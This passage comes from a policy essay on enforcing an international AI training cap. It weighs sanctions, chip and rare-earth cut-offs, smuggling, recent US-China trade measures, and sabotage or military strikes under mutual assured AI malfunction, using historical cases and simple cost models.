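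The WTO's rules also limit the penalty by basing it on the complainant's loss rather than the violator's gain. A penalty of 21 million dollars a year gives the United States little reason to change a law. If an AI treaty copied this rule, a small member could threaten only a small penalty, and it would first have to put a price on the harm that a foreign training run had done to it. Most members would therefore have to rely on a great power's rivals to punish it.

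### Germany and Russian gas

Large economies can afford more expensive sanctions, but they don't know the cost in advance. In 2021 Russia supplied 55 per cent of Germany's gas, 34 per cent of its oil and 26 per cent of its coal (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023, *The Power of Substitution*). When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans had to consider whether their country could stop buying this fuel.

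On March 7, Rüdiger Bachmann and eight other economists estimated that a complete stop would lower Germany's GDP by 0.5 to 3 per cent, which they considered substantial but manageable. Others predicted economic collapse. Moll and colleagues quote Martin Brudermüller, chief executive of the chemical company BASF, who asked at the end of March, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?"

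The European Union phased in its bans on Russian fuels, giving importers between four and eight months to adjust. In April 2022 it agreed to ban coal from August, and in June it agreed to ban seaborne crude oil from December and refined oil products from the following February. It exempted crude oil arriving by pipeline, and none of that year's sanctions banned Russian gas, on which Germany depended most. These delays and exemptions lowered $s$, but they also let Russia keep earning money from its most important exports.

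Russia itself then cut off the gas in the summer of 2022. German gas consumption fell by 20 per cent, but GDP grew by 2 per cent that year, according to Brookings' summary of *The Power of Substitution*. GDP shrank by 0.5 per cent in the last quarter of 2022 and by 0.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2023.

Moll and colleagues conclude that households and firms adapted and that the direct cost was moderate. Moll and Schularick had helped write the March forecast, so they were assessing their own prediction. The cut-off came several months later than an immediate embargo would have, which gave Germany time to find other suppliers, so it was not quite the test they had proposed. The 2 per cent growth figure also doesn't measure the loss, which depends on how much the economy would have grown with Russian gas. And GDP is a poor guide to what voters felt, since real wages in Germany fell by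 more in 2022 than in any year since records began in 1950.

Even so, the predictions of collapse were badly wrong. A government deciding on sanctions must rely on expected costs, and much of its information comes from the companies that would lose most, which have a strong incentive to emphasize the danger. A defector can therefore expect some industries in the sanctioning state to argue for restraint. Governments could reduce this problem by commissioning independent estimates and building up stockpiles before they sign a treaty.

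The German case is less encouraging when applied to the defector. If Germany could manage without the supplier of more than half its gas, a defector could probably replace much of what the punishers withheld, perhaps with help from third countries. Adaptation therefore lowers $\Delta q$ as well as the punisher's $s$.

### What it would cost to sanction China

China's economy is about ten times the size of Russia's, and China trades more goods than any other country. The Atlantic Council's *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, written with the research firm Rhodium Group in 2023, examines what the rich democracies of the Group of Seven (G7) could do if China put pressure on Taiwan.

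The mildest financial option is to sanction a small bank. The United States did this to the Bank of Kunlun in 2012 over its dealings with Iran, and to the Bank of Dandong in 2017 over North Korea. Neither action did much harm to the world economy. But both banks stayed connected to the rest of China's banking system, and other Chinese banks could have financed the same customers.

The harshest option is to cut off China's central bank and its four largest commercial banks. The Atlantic Council estimates that this would put at least $3 trillion in trade and financial flows, nearly the annual GDP of the United Kingdom, at immediate risk of disruption. This figure measures activity that might be interrupted, and the eventual loss could be much smaller. It is also rough, because Chinese banks don't systematically report the payments they settle, so the researchers assumed that the four banks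 handled a share of China's trade and investment equal to their share of the banking system's foreign assets.

The Atlantic Council expects most of the disruption to come early. Chinese companies would gradually move their business to banks not under sanctions, and a weaker currency would eventually make China's exports more competitive. The Council doubts that such sanctions have a clear long-term benefit and thinks they are less credible as a deterrent because they would hurt China and the rest of the world equally.

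Governments would probably look for something between these extremes, such as an industry in which China is more dependent on the G7 than the reverse. Aerospace seems a good candidate. Restrictions would directly affect only about 2.2 billion dollars of G7 exports to China, but Chinese retaliation could affect another 33 billion dollars of aircraft and parts, fifteen times as much. A punisher that counted only its direct losses would therefore greatly underestimate $s$.

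A follow-up study, Rhodium Group's *Retaliation and Resilience*, estimates how much China could do in response. If the United States acted alone and curtailed its exports, more than 79 billion dollars of American goods and services would be at risk. For sanctions by the whole G7, the exposure is much larger:

| What is at risk for the G7 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| **Exports of goods to China** | 358 |
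| **Imports of goods that China could restrict** | 477 |
| **Direct investment in China** | 460 |

The first two figures are annual trade and the third is a stock of assets, so they shouldn't be added together. China would also suffer, because nearly 45 million Chinese jobs depend on demand from the G7. Rhodium Group therefore thinks China would restrict goods that the G7 can't easily replace, such as rare earths, rather than match each measure. It expects both sides to become less vulnerable over time. Western companies are moving their supply chains, which will weaken China's retaliation, and China is building payment systems that don't need the dollar, which will weaken the original sanctions.

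The United States and China have already shown how quickly they may become unwilling to bear the cost of restricting trade. In April 2025 the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 per cent, and China raised its tariffs on American goods to 125 per cent. About a month later, each cut them by 115 percentage points. Neither side had broken an AI agreement, and the aims of the tariffs were partly commercial. But a state that broke AI limits would notice that both governments preferred a truce to a nearly complete halt in trade.

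Officials whom the Atlantic Council consulted nearly all agreed that the G7 would impose sanctions if China seized Taiwan by force, but they were much less sure about lesser provocations. An illegal training run would produce no footage of destroyed cities, and the case for sanctions would rest on a forecast of the danger from a model that might not yet exist. A government would need to be very confident in that forecast before it put hundreds of billions of dollars of trade at risk.

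### Too slow for a training run

Economic sanctions usually take longer to work than a defector needs to train a model. In Morgan and colleagues' dataset, the average completed case lasted 2.43 years. About half ended within a year and three quarters within 2.7 years. The cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, which were more prominent and excluded mere threats, lasted 6.4 years on average.

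Even analysts who expect sanctions to work expect them to take time. According to Pape, Hufbauer and Schott told Congress in December 1990 that sanctions would probably make Iraq leave Kuwait, but only after "one to two years". The American-led coalition went to war the next month. The Atlantic Council warns that Taiwan, without military help, would probably fall before sanctions could seriously weaken China's forces.

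The forbidden run described earlier would take two weeks. A whole programme to overtake a rival would take longer, and in Gan's model the shortest response window that could sustain an agreement was 6.89 months. The historical record allows a rough estimate of what sanctions could achieve in that time. Suppose that cases end at a steady pace during the first year, reaching 49.4 per cent by its end, and that 40.8 per cent of them end in success. With the earlier figures for $q$ and $L$, the punisher's expected gain would be:

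| Time before the project succeeds | Chance that sanctions stop it | Expected gain, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| **Two weeks** | 0.8% | 5 |
| **6.89 months** | 11.6% | 70 |
| **One year** | 20.2% | 120 |

Sanctions that cost 100 billion dollars are worth imposing only if the project needs about a year. If retaliation raises the cost to 180 billion, they are not worth imposing at all. Both results assume that most of the cost comes at the start, as the Atlantic Council expects of financial sanctions. If the cost built up evenly, two weeks of sanctions would be cheap but would still have almost no chance of stopping the run.

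The estimate is probably generous because it includes trade disputes and cases that ended at the threat stage, and it treats a determined defector as an average target. The durations are also imprecise because, when governments stopped mentioning a threat, Morgan and colleagues recorded it as ending a year after it last appeared in the news.

If members agreed on sanctions before any breach, they would avoid the delay while governments negotiate, but the defector would still need to feel the losses and decide that the project was not worth them. Members could avoid this second delay by withholding something the project physically needs. Pape calls this a strategic embargo and distinguishes it from ordinary sanctions because it can hold back a rival's military capabilities whether or not the rival changes its mind. Advanced chips are the obvious choice for an AI project, though an embargo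 on new chips would do little to stop a run for which the defector already had enough.

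## Cutting off chips, chipmaking equipment and critical minerals

Cutting off AI chips, unlike a general embargo, directly slows the forbidden project, so the sanctioning state benefits even if the violator never gives in.

This changes the result of the renegotiation test. In the two-state game, State B lost 0.5 a round from its embargo, and the embargo collapsed because B had no reason to continue it. Suppose instead that B withholds chips, and that slowing a rival's AI is worth $g$ to B in each round. B then prefers to continue whenever $g > 0.5$. Some of this gain remains after the defector finishes the forbidden model, because the defector needs more chips to run many copies and to train a successor.

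American policy towards China gives this some support. The United States imposed its first sweeping controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, and four years later it still bans sales of its best AI chips to China. By contrast, its 145 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods lasted about a month. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, puts the cost of the chip controls to American and allied firms at hundreds of billions of dollars.

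As with other sanctions between rivals, a state that gains from cutting off supplies may be slow to restore them. Cut-offs are therefore better at delaying a breach than at persuading a state to reverse one.

### Who controls each step

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most AI chips. Washington can stop shipments of finished chips immediately by revoking the sellers' licences, but the defector keeps the chips it already has. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.) The forbidden run described earlier would need about 10,000, or 0.5 per cent of that stock.

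The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of these processors in only a couple of plants, according to a post by MIRI's technical governance team. China has its own foundry, SMIC, but its best mass-production process fits half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chips. Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, still used TSMC-made processors in its top chip of 2025.

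An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate this market. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, memory currently limits Huawei's chip production more than anything else. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about half of them with a slower kind of memory and 430,000 with Samsung memory that Huawei had stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in during 2025. Chinese high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000.

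Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2026, so the stockpile has softened the cut-off for about two years. Huawei's total output this year will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, that figure could stay at around 1 per cent through 2028.

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the smallest transistors, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030. Withholding these machines takes years to affect a defector's compute, because existing factories keep running on older equipment. But it makes the other cut-offs last, since a state without the machines cannot easily replace the chips it used to import.

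ASML also sells the older immersion machines that Chinese foundries use. As of December 2025, restrictions on those machines covered only some Chinese companies, and a US House committee had recommended barring all such sales to China, according to Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*.

### How much time a cut-off buys

Gan's model of a pause assumed that a country's compute doubles every six months. Suppose that a defector puts all of its chips into the forbidden project, and that a total cut-off freezes the stock at its present size. A project that would have taken $T$ months then takes

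$$\frac{6}{\ln 2}\left(2^{T/6} - 1\right) \text{ months.}$$

| Time the project would have taken | Time after a total cut-off | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| **Two weeks** | Two weeks and nine hours | Nine hours |
| **6 months** | 8.7 months | 2.7 months |
| **6.89 months** | 10.5 months | 3.6 months |
| **12 months** | 26 months | 14 months |
| **18 months** | 61 months | 43 months |

A cut-off can greatly delay a programme that is still waiting for chips it needs, but it can't stop a training run that is ready to start. The third row shows the shortest response window that could sustain an agreement in Gan's example. In that case, a cut-off would give the other members about three and a half more months to find another response.

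The state's stock of chips would probably not shrink much. MIRI's team points out that chips break down with use, so a state that can't buy more will slowly lose compute. But if one chip in ten failed each year, China would lose about 200,000 H100-equivalents annually. That is less than the 230,000 that make up 1 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, and Huawei alone could replace them.

Better training methods would reduce the delay. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, the frozen chips become three times as useful in a year. A project that would have taken 12 months, with both chips and methods improving, would take about 19 months after the cut-off, a delay of 7 months instead of the 14 in the table.

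A shortage of chips may also slow research into better methods. Phillips-Robins notes that in 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research, not for training or running its public models. But nobody knows how much slower progress would be with fewer chips, and a defector could use methods that researchers elsewhere had published.

A cut-off is also of limited use once the model has been trained. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few chips in a single cluster. A cut-off would still limit how many copies of a dangerous model the defector could run, but a few might be enough, depending on what the model could do.

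### Smuggling and substitution

The table assumes that no new chips get through. Epoch AI estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of the country's compute. Court documents and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled H100-equivalents.

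Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China. Epoch AI regards the difference as consistent with smuggling.

Even partial leaks can greatly shorten the delay a cut-off causes. If smuggling and domestic production let a defector double its chips once a year instead of twice, a project that would have taken 12 months takes just under 16. The delay is less than 4 months, compared with 14 under a complete cut-off. This calculation again leaves out improvements in methods. Barnett adds that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips before it begins. A state planning a breach has the same incentive, and its purchases may look like ordinary commerce until the breach.

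Replacing imported chips with domestic ones is slower. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could provide, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

However, these comparisons are more useful for predicting who would win a race than for judging whether a state could break AI limits. Under a treaty, the other members would have stopped training large models, so the defector would only need enough chips to exceed the cap, not enough to match Nvidia. An output of 230,000 H100-equivalents a year is 1 per cent of Nvidia's, but in theory it is enough for 23 simultaneous training runs of the forbidden size.

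### Does selling chips create leverage?

A state can't threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell. If the United States banned all chip exports to China before signing a treaty, it would have no chip sales left to cut off after a Chinese breach. It could only promise to lift the ban as a reward for compliance, or threaten to enforce it better.

Some writers conclude that the United States should keep selling chips to China. Sheehan (2025), in *Better for China To Be Reliant On Us Than Self-Sufficient*, compares chips to dollar payment systems, which give Washington power over other countries only while those countries use them. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that bans push China to build its own chip industry faster.

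Phillips-Robins doesn't think the decision to sell was wise, but explains how officials could use it as leverage. An export licence can specify the number of chips and an expiry date, and the Commerce Department can revoke it at any time. Officials could approve small shipments one by one and hold each back until Beijing made progress on something Washington wanted. The United States had already treated Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates similarly. Trump promised them vast chip deals in May 2025, but approvals took six months and covered only 35,000 of Nvidia's latest chips.

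Opponents of chip sales to China doubt that the sales would make it dependent on U.S. technology. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won’t Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares chips to generators, which their manufacturer cannot control once they are sold. Customers can also change suppliers. Anthropic moved most of its computing away from Nvidia's chips, and Google now trains its Gemini models on its own chips.

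China has stronger reasons than these companies to switch. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* says that Beijing has spent more than 150 billion dollars since 2014 on making its chip industry self-sufficient, so the policy is much older than the American controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China to protect demand for Huawei's chips by restricting American ones in important sectors. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) said that Beijing had shown little enthusiasm for Nvidia's H200, one of the American chips on offer, because Chinese firms had learned that access could end abruptly. Buyers who take that threat seriously will try to avoid depending on American chips.

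The opponents have the better argument on AI limits, because a cut-off affects only future deliveries. Phillips-Robins cites an IFP estimate that China would buy more than 2 million H200-class chips in a year if Washington allowed it. An H200 has about as much raw computing power as an H100, so these purchases would double the stock China had at the end of 2025. The United States could then threaten to withhold the next 2 million, but China would already have twice as many chips, and it could wait for the last shipment before breaking the limits. If Washington sold only 200,000 a year, the danger would be small, but a cut-off would deprive China of chips equal to only a tenth of its stock in the first year.

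Selling chips would be safer within a treaty, because inspectors could watch how members used them. The sales would still increase what a state could do after expelling the inspectors.

Just Security suggests renting out computing power in data centres instead. The owner of a data centre can end a rental in the middle of a training run. A seller of ordinary chips cannot, although a remote off switch in the chips might give the seller similar power. But a government planning to break a treaty would presumably use its own chips for the forbidden run and rent chips for its lawful work. Ending the rental would then harm the government by forcing it to choose between the two, but might not stop the run.

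### Chips and rare earths in 2025 and 2026

The United States and China have each restricted goods the other needs, with American controls on chips and Chinese controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in products from smartphones to fighter jets. Neither government was enforcing an AI agreement, but their dispute is evidence of how long each will keep such restrictions in place.

| Measures | Who eased them | After how long | Reported cost or price |
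|---|---|---|---|
| **Tariffs of 145% (US) and 125% (China), April 2025** | Both | About a month | A nearly complete halt in trade if they had stayed |
| **US ban on H20 chips, April 2025** | US | About four months | Nvidia gives the US government 15% of its revenue from the sales |
| **US blacklist extension and wider Chinese mineral controls, autumn 2025** | Both, for a year | About six weeks | Possible halts in producing smartphones and F-35 jets |
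| **US policy of refusing licences for H200 chips** | US, January 2026 | 22 months after the chip's release | No known concession from China |
| **US limits on chips in foreign data centres, November 2026** | Nobody so far | | A Chinese threat of countermeasures |

In April 2025, while the two governments were raising tariffs, China introduced its first controls on certain rare earths, and the United States banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American rules. The Cairo Review expected that the mineral controls would stop production at electric vehicle makers and that costs would rise as Western countries built new supply chains. The United States let H20 sales resume in August.

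On September 30, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. In October, China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and added restrictions on industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology. Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and both governments paused the new measures for a year. The American pause began on November 10 (Federal Register, 2025). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the Chinese pause.

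The pause suggests that control of minerals can make Washington give up a restriction on technology. In exchange, China suspended its own new controls, so it isn't clear which government gave up more. Phillips-Robins points out that the bargain didn't include American AI chips. Six weeks later, in December, Trump announced sales of the H200 anyway, apparently without getting anything in return.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. Officials would judge H200 applications case by case instead of normally refusing them. The rule capped shipments of a chip to China at half the number sold for use in the United States and required independent testing. But a potential defector would notice that the United States had relaxed a control without any change in China's behaviour.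 The administration hoped that Nvidia would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, which shows that even a sanction that slows a rival can lose support when officials see an advantage in selling.

In 2026 the United States began to close loopholes in its chip export controls. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains guidance from May 31 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies also need licences for advanced chips. But Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. One provider was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. It has reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion.

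In September, while Xi was visiting Washington, the two governments extended their truce from November 10 to January 10, 2027. EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) reported that they had earlier agreed on two six-month extensions but settled for two months because of concerns about compliance. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reported that on November 9 China extended its side of the truce, which also covered sanctions on American firms and special port fees.

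A week later, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules. Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify their users, and companies need new licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences.

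The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). BigGo Finance reported that the summit brought no breakthrough on chips or rare earths. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said on November 20 that extending the truce further would depend largely on how much rare earth China shipped and how quickly. He also defended the new chip rules as closing loopholes without banning sales outright, and thought any Chinese retaliation would be disproportionate.

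Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If Trump is right, fear of retaliation weakened enforcement of an existing control. A government can relax enforcement this way without announcing a concession or lifting the ban, and the chips that still get through may be enough for a defector.

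The United States kept its ban on the best chips throughout two rounds of Chinese mineral controls, but was willing to trade or give away lesser restrictions. This is some evidence that a chip cut-off could last longer than ordinary economic sanctions. It is not evidence that a cut-off would make China abandon a forbidden project, because the United States was trying to keep its lead in AI and never offered to lift the controls in exchange for a halt to large training runs.

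It's also hard to predict how either government would behave after a real breach. Washington might tolerate more retaliation if it thought the forbidden model was dangerous and not just a competitor's product. But Beijing would presumably retaliate harder to protect a project it had already broken a treaty to pursue.

### If the United States broke the limits

A chip cut-off would be much harder to use against the United States. Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute installed since 2022 has gone there and about 10 per cent to China. If the United States broke the limits, it could therefore do a great deal of forbidden work before it needed more chips.

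Taiwan could stop the supply of new processors more effectively than any other government, because TSMC makes almost all of them. South Korea could withhold most high-bandwidth memory, although Micron would remain an American source. The Netherlands could refuse to sell lithography machines, but this would mainly affect factories that TSMC and others had yet to equip. Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, and the Netherlands is a NATO ally, so each seems unlikely to impose a cut-off against Washington's wishes, and a joint cut-off by all three seems even less likely.

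China has the motive, and its control of rare earths could hurt the American economy. But a data centre that is already running doesn't need new shipments of rare earths, so the threat would work like an ordinary economic sanction, by making the American government want a settlement. It might work faster than most, judging by the truce of autumn 2025. China would have to expect retaliation in kind, though, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

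MIRI's plan would reduce the imbalance by placing every member's large chip clusters under monitoring. A state that withdrew would have to help neutralize its clusters over 12 months. That might restrain a government that withdraws lawfully, but one that had already broken the cap could refuse to help and keep its chips.

An agreement that relied on chip cut-offs would therefore threaten China far more than the United States, and Beijing would have good reason to ask for a different penalty for American breaches. It would also have reason to keep its mineral controls suspended rather than abolish them in a trade deal, because American manufacturers can import the minerals during the suspension and China can still threaten to cut off the supply. The suspension must now be renewed by January 10.

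## Sabotage and military force

Once a state has the chips for a training run, the other members would have to disrupt the project itself to stop it. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would do this to one another even without a treaty. Under what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that bids for AI dominance should expect its rivals to disable its projects.

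Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on pre-emption, so rivals act before a project succeeds. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, rivals would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and turn to missile strikes on data centres only if milder measures failed. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and quickly produce much more capable successors.

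In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three claims and gives a personal probability for each. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) For simplicity, the United States is the country racing ahead and China is the one trying to stop it.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| **China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence** | 70% |
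| **If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months** | 60% |
| **If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war** | 60% |
| **All three** | About 25% |

The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China acts and the United States does not back down, which could lead to war. The claims also depend on one another, because China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to fight.

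### Seeing the threat in time

Delaney expects Chinese intelligence to follow American AI projects closely, but thinks officials may struggle to believe predictions about superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones.

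Even an alert government might not know when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an obvious event, while AI improves in many small steps. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find this progress harder to observe than MAIM's supporters admit. David Abecassis of MIRI adds that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could set an earlier red line if it proved faster. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals, for example, have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold.

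Deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat of consequences for crossing it, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*. A treaty would help by setting a training cap, which would serve as the red line. Miles Brundage, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), sees a critical difference between a pre-emptive strike and a coalition's threat against a state that has violated well-defined standards.

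A cap on AI meant to leave a wide safety margin is far below superintelligence. A state that crossed it would give the other members a clear legal reason to attack when they had little to fear from the model itself. By the time they had more to fear, that state might have crossed several further thresholds without provoking an attack.

### Whether sabotage would work

Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects easy to disrupt. The hardware costs billions of dollars and gives off so much heat that developers can't easily put it underground, and security at most laboratories is lax. The best-known critique of MAIM is *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from RAND, an American research institute. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates one of its main objections, that neither the United States nor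 China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Both sides may be right, because they have different tasks in mind. Stopping one training run in an undeclared data centre is much easier than disabling a great power's whole AI industry. If the United States or China openly renounced the limits, its rival would face the harder task.

A state that fears sabotage will also try to protect its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. According to MIRI's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security would have to be strong enough to keep AI models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the projects. Delaney suggests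 that anyone who wants MAIM to work should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity.

Mazarr recommends nearly the opposite. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would disperse and protect its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict. Resilience could make a war over AI less likely, but under a treaty it would also protect a state that broke the limits. Governments that wanted both well-defended data centres and a way to stop forbidden training would have to agree beforehand on how to disable one another's chips.

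Even effective sabotage may be a weak deterrent. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so it may as well try. This is the problem with a penalty of $F = 0$. Losing its chips might deter a state from a breach that promised a modest advantage, but probably not from one that offered a chance to dominate the world. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project would divert money from research, and that a state which kept racing despite mild sabotage would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures.

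### The risk of war

Force can remove the danger instead of only penalizing the state that created it, so the punisher has a reason to use it even after the breach. Economic sanctions were worth imposing if they cost less than $L\,\Delta q$, the punisher's loss from a successful project times the reduction in its chance of success. For an attack on a nuclear power, let $w$ be the probability that it leads to nuclear war and $W$ the cost of that war. Leaving aside smaller costs, the attack is worthwhile if

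$$wW < L\,\Delta q.$$

Suppose an attack would lower the project's chance of success from 60 to 10 per cent, so that $\Delta q$ is 0.5, compared with 0.15 for sanctions in the earlier example. Suppose also that a nuclear war would cost the punisher the equivalent of 100 trillion dollars, a little less than the world economy produces in a year.

| Punisher's loss if the project succeeds | Expected gain from the attack | Highest acceptable chance of nuclear war |
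|---|---|---|
| **1 trillion dollars** | 0.5 trillion | 0.5% |
| **10 trillion dollars** | 5 trillion | 5% |
| **100 trillion dollars** | 50 trillion | 50% |

In the first row, the punisher might spend up to 150 billion dollars on sanctions but should refuse even a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war. A threat to openly attack a nuclear power is credible only if the punisher thinks losing the AI race would be nearly as bad as a nuclear war.

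Hendrycks and Khoja think great powers will come to see it that way. A state that alone had superintelligence might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and the rivals could not trust a promise that it wouldn't. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in Kreps and colleagues' volume. He argues that a state could defeat even a perfect missile defence, for example by smuggling small nuclear devices into the other country, and that nobody could properly test a plan to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces at once. If Fearon is right, states have less reason to attack a rival's AI project, since they could still defend themselves after it succeeded. They also have more reason to fear retaliation, because even a state with much weaker AI could answer a threat to its vital interests with nuclear weapons.

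However, governments will act on what they believe about superintelligence, as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume. Rehman and colleagues fear that MAIM would therefore produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough and liable to misread them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer for a world without AI limits, but members of a treaty have other ways to respond to a breach, and threatening force would add to the danger.

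Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless activity. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war unlikely. They think a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent a rival's. A defector that had already achieved breakout might therefore attack states that were trying to catch up.

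Covert sabotage carries less risk than a military strike because the victim may not be able to prove who did it. Delaney notes that cyberattacks are already common between rivals, unlike missile strikes on civilian AI projects, so a government might try sabotage when it would never consider a strike. Covert sabotage would fall outside MIRI's draft treaty, which requires a state taking Protective Actions to publish their purpose and targets.

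### Whether frightened leaders would follow through

Barnett acknowledges that leaders might be unwilling to commit to military force, which would leave too little deterrence. But Barnett thinks leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the limits too. This could help with the problem described earlier of a government too afraid of a race to resume its own training, because the same fear would give it a reason to destroy the defector's project.

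A leader who accepts limits on AI wouldn't necessarily go to war to enforce them. A government that pauses AI development gives up some economic and military benefits in return for similar restraint by others, but one that attacks a nuclear power could lose its cities. Some governments may also join without being very afraid of AI, because the limits hold back a rival or because an ally asks them to.

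A frightened punisher can also settle. Gan's model of a pause doesn't include force, but its payoffs allow a rough comparison between striking and resuming development. Suppose a strike restores the pause, worth 2.5 to the injured country, unless it starts a war, which counts as a catastrophe worth 0. If the probability of war is $w$, the strike is worth $2.5(1-w)$. Resuming development is worth 1.0, so striking is better if the risk of war is below 60 per cent. This supports Barnett, though it depends on Gan's assumption that strategic control is worth four times as much as survival.

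The result changes if the defector offers to stop. As before, accepting is worth $2.5 - 1.9x$, where $x$ is the probability of a second, successful breach. Striking is better only if

$$2.5w < 1.9x, \quad \text{which means} \quad w < 0.76x.$$

If there is a one in five chance that the defector would cheat again successfully, the injured country should strike only if the risk of war is below about 15 per cent.

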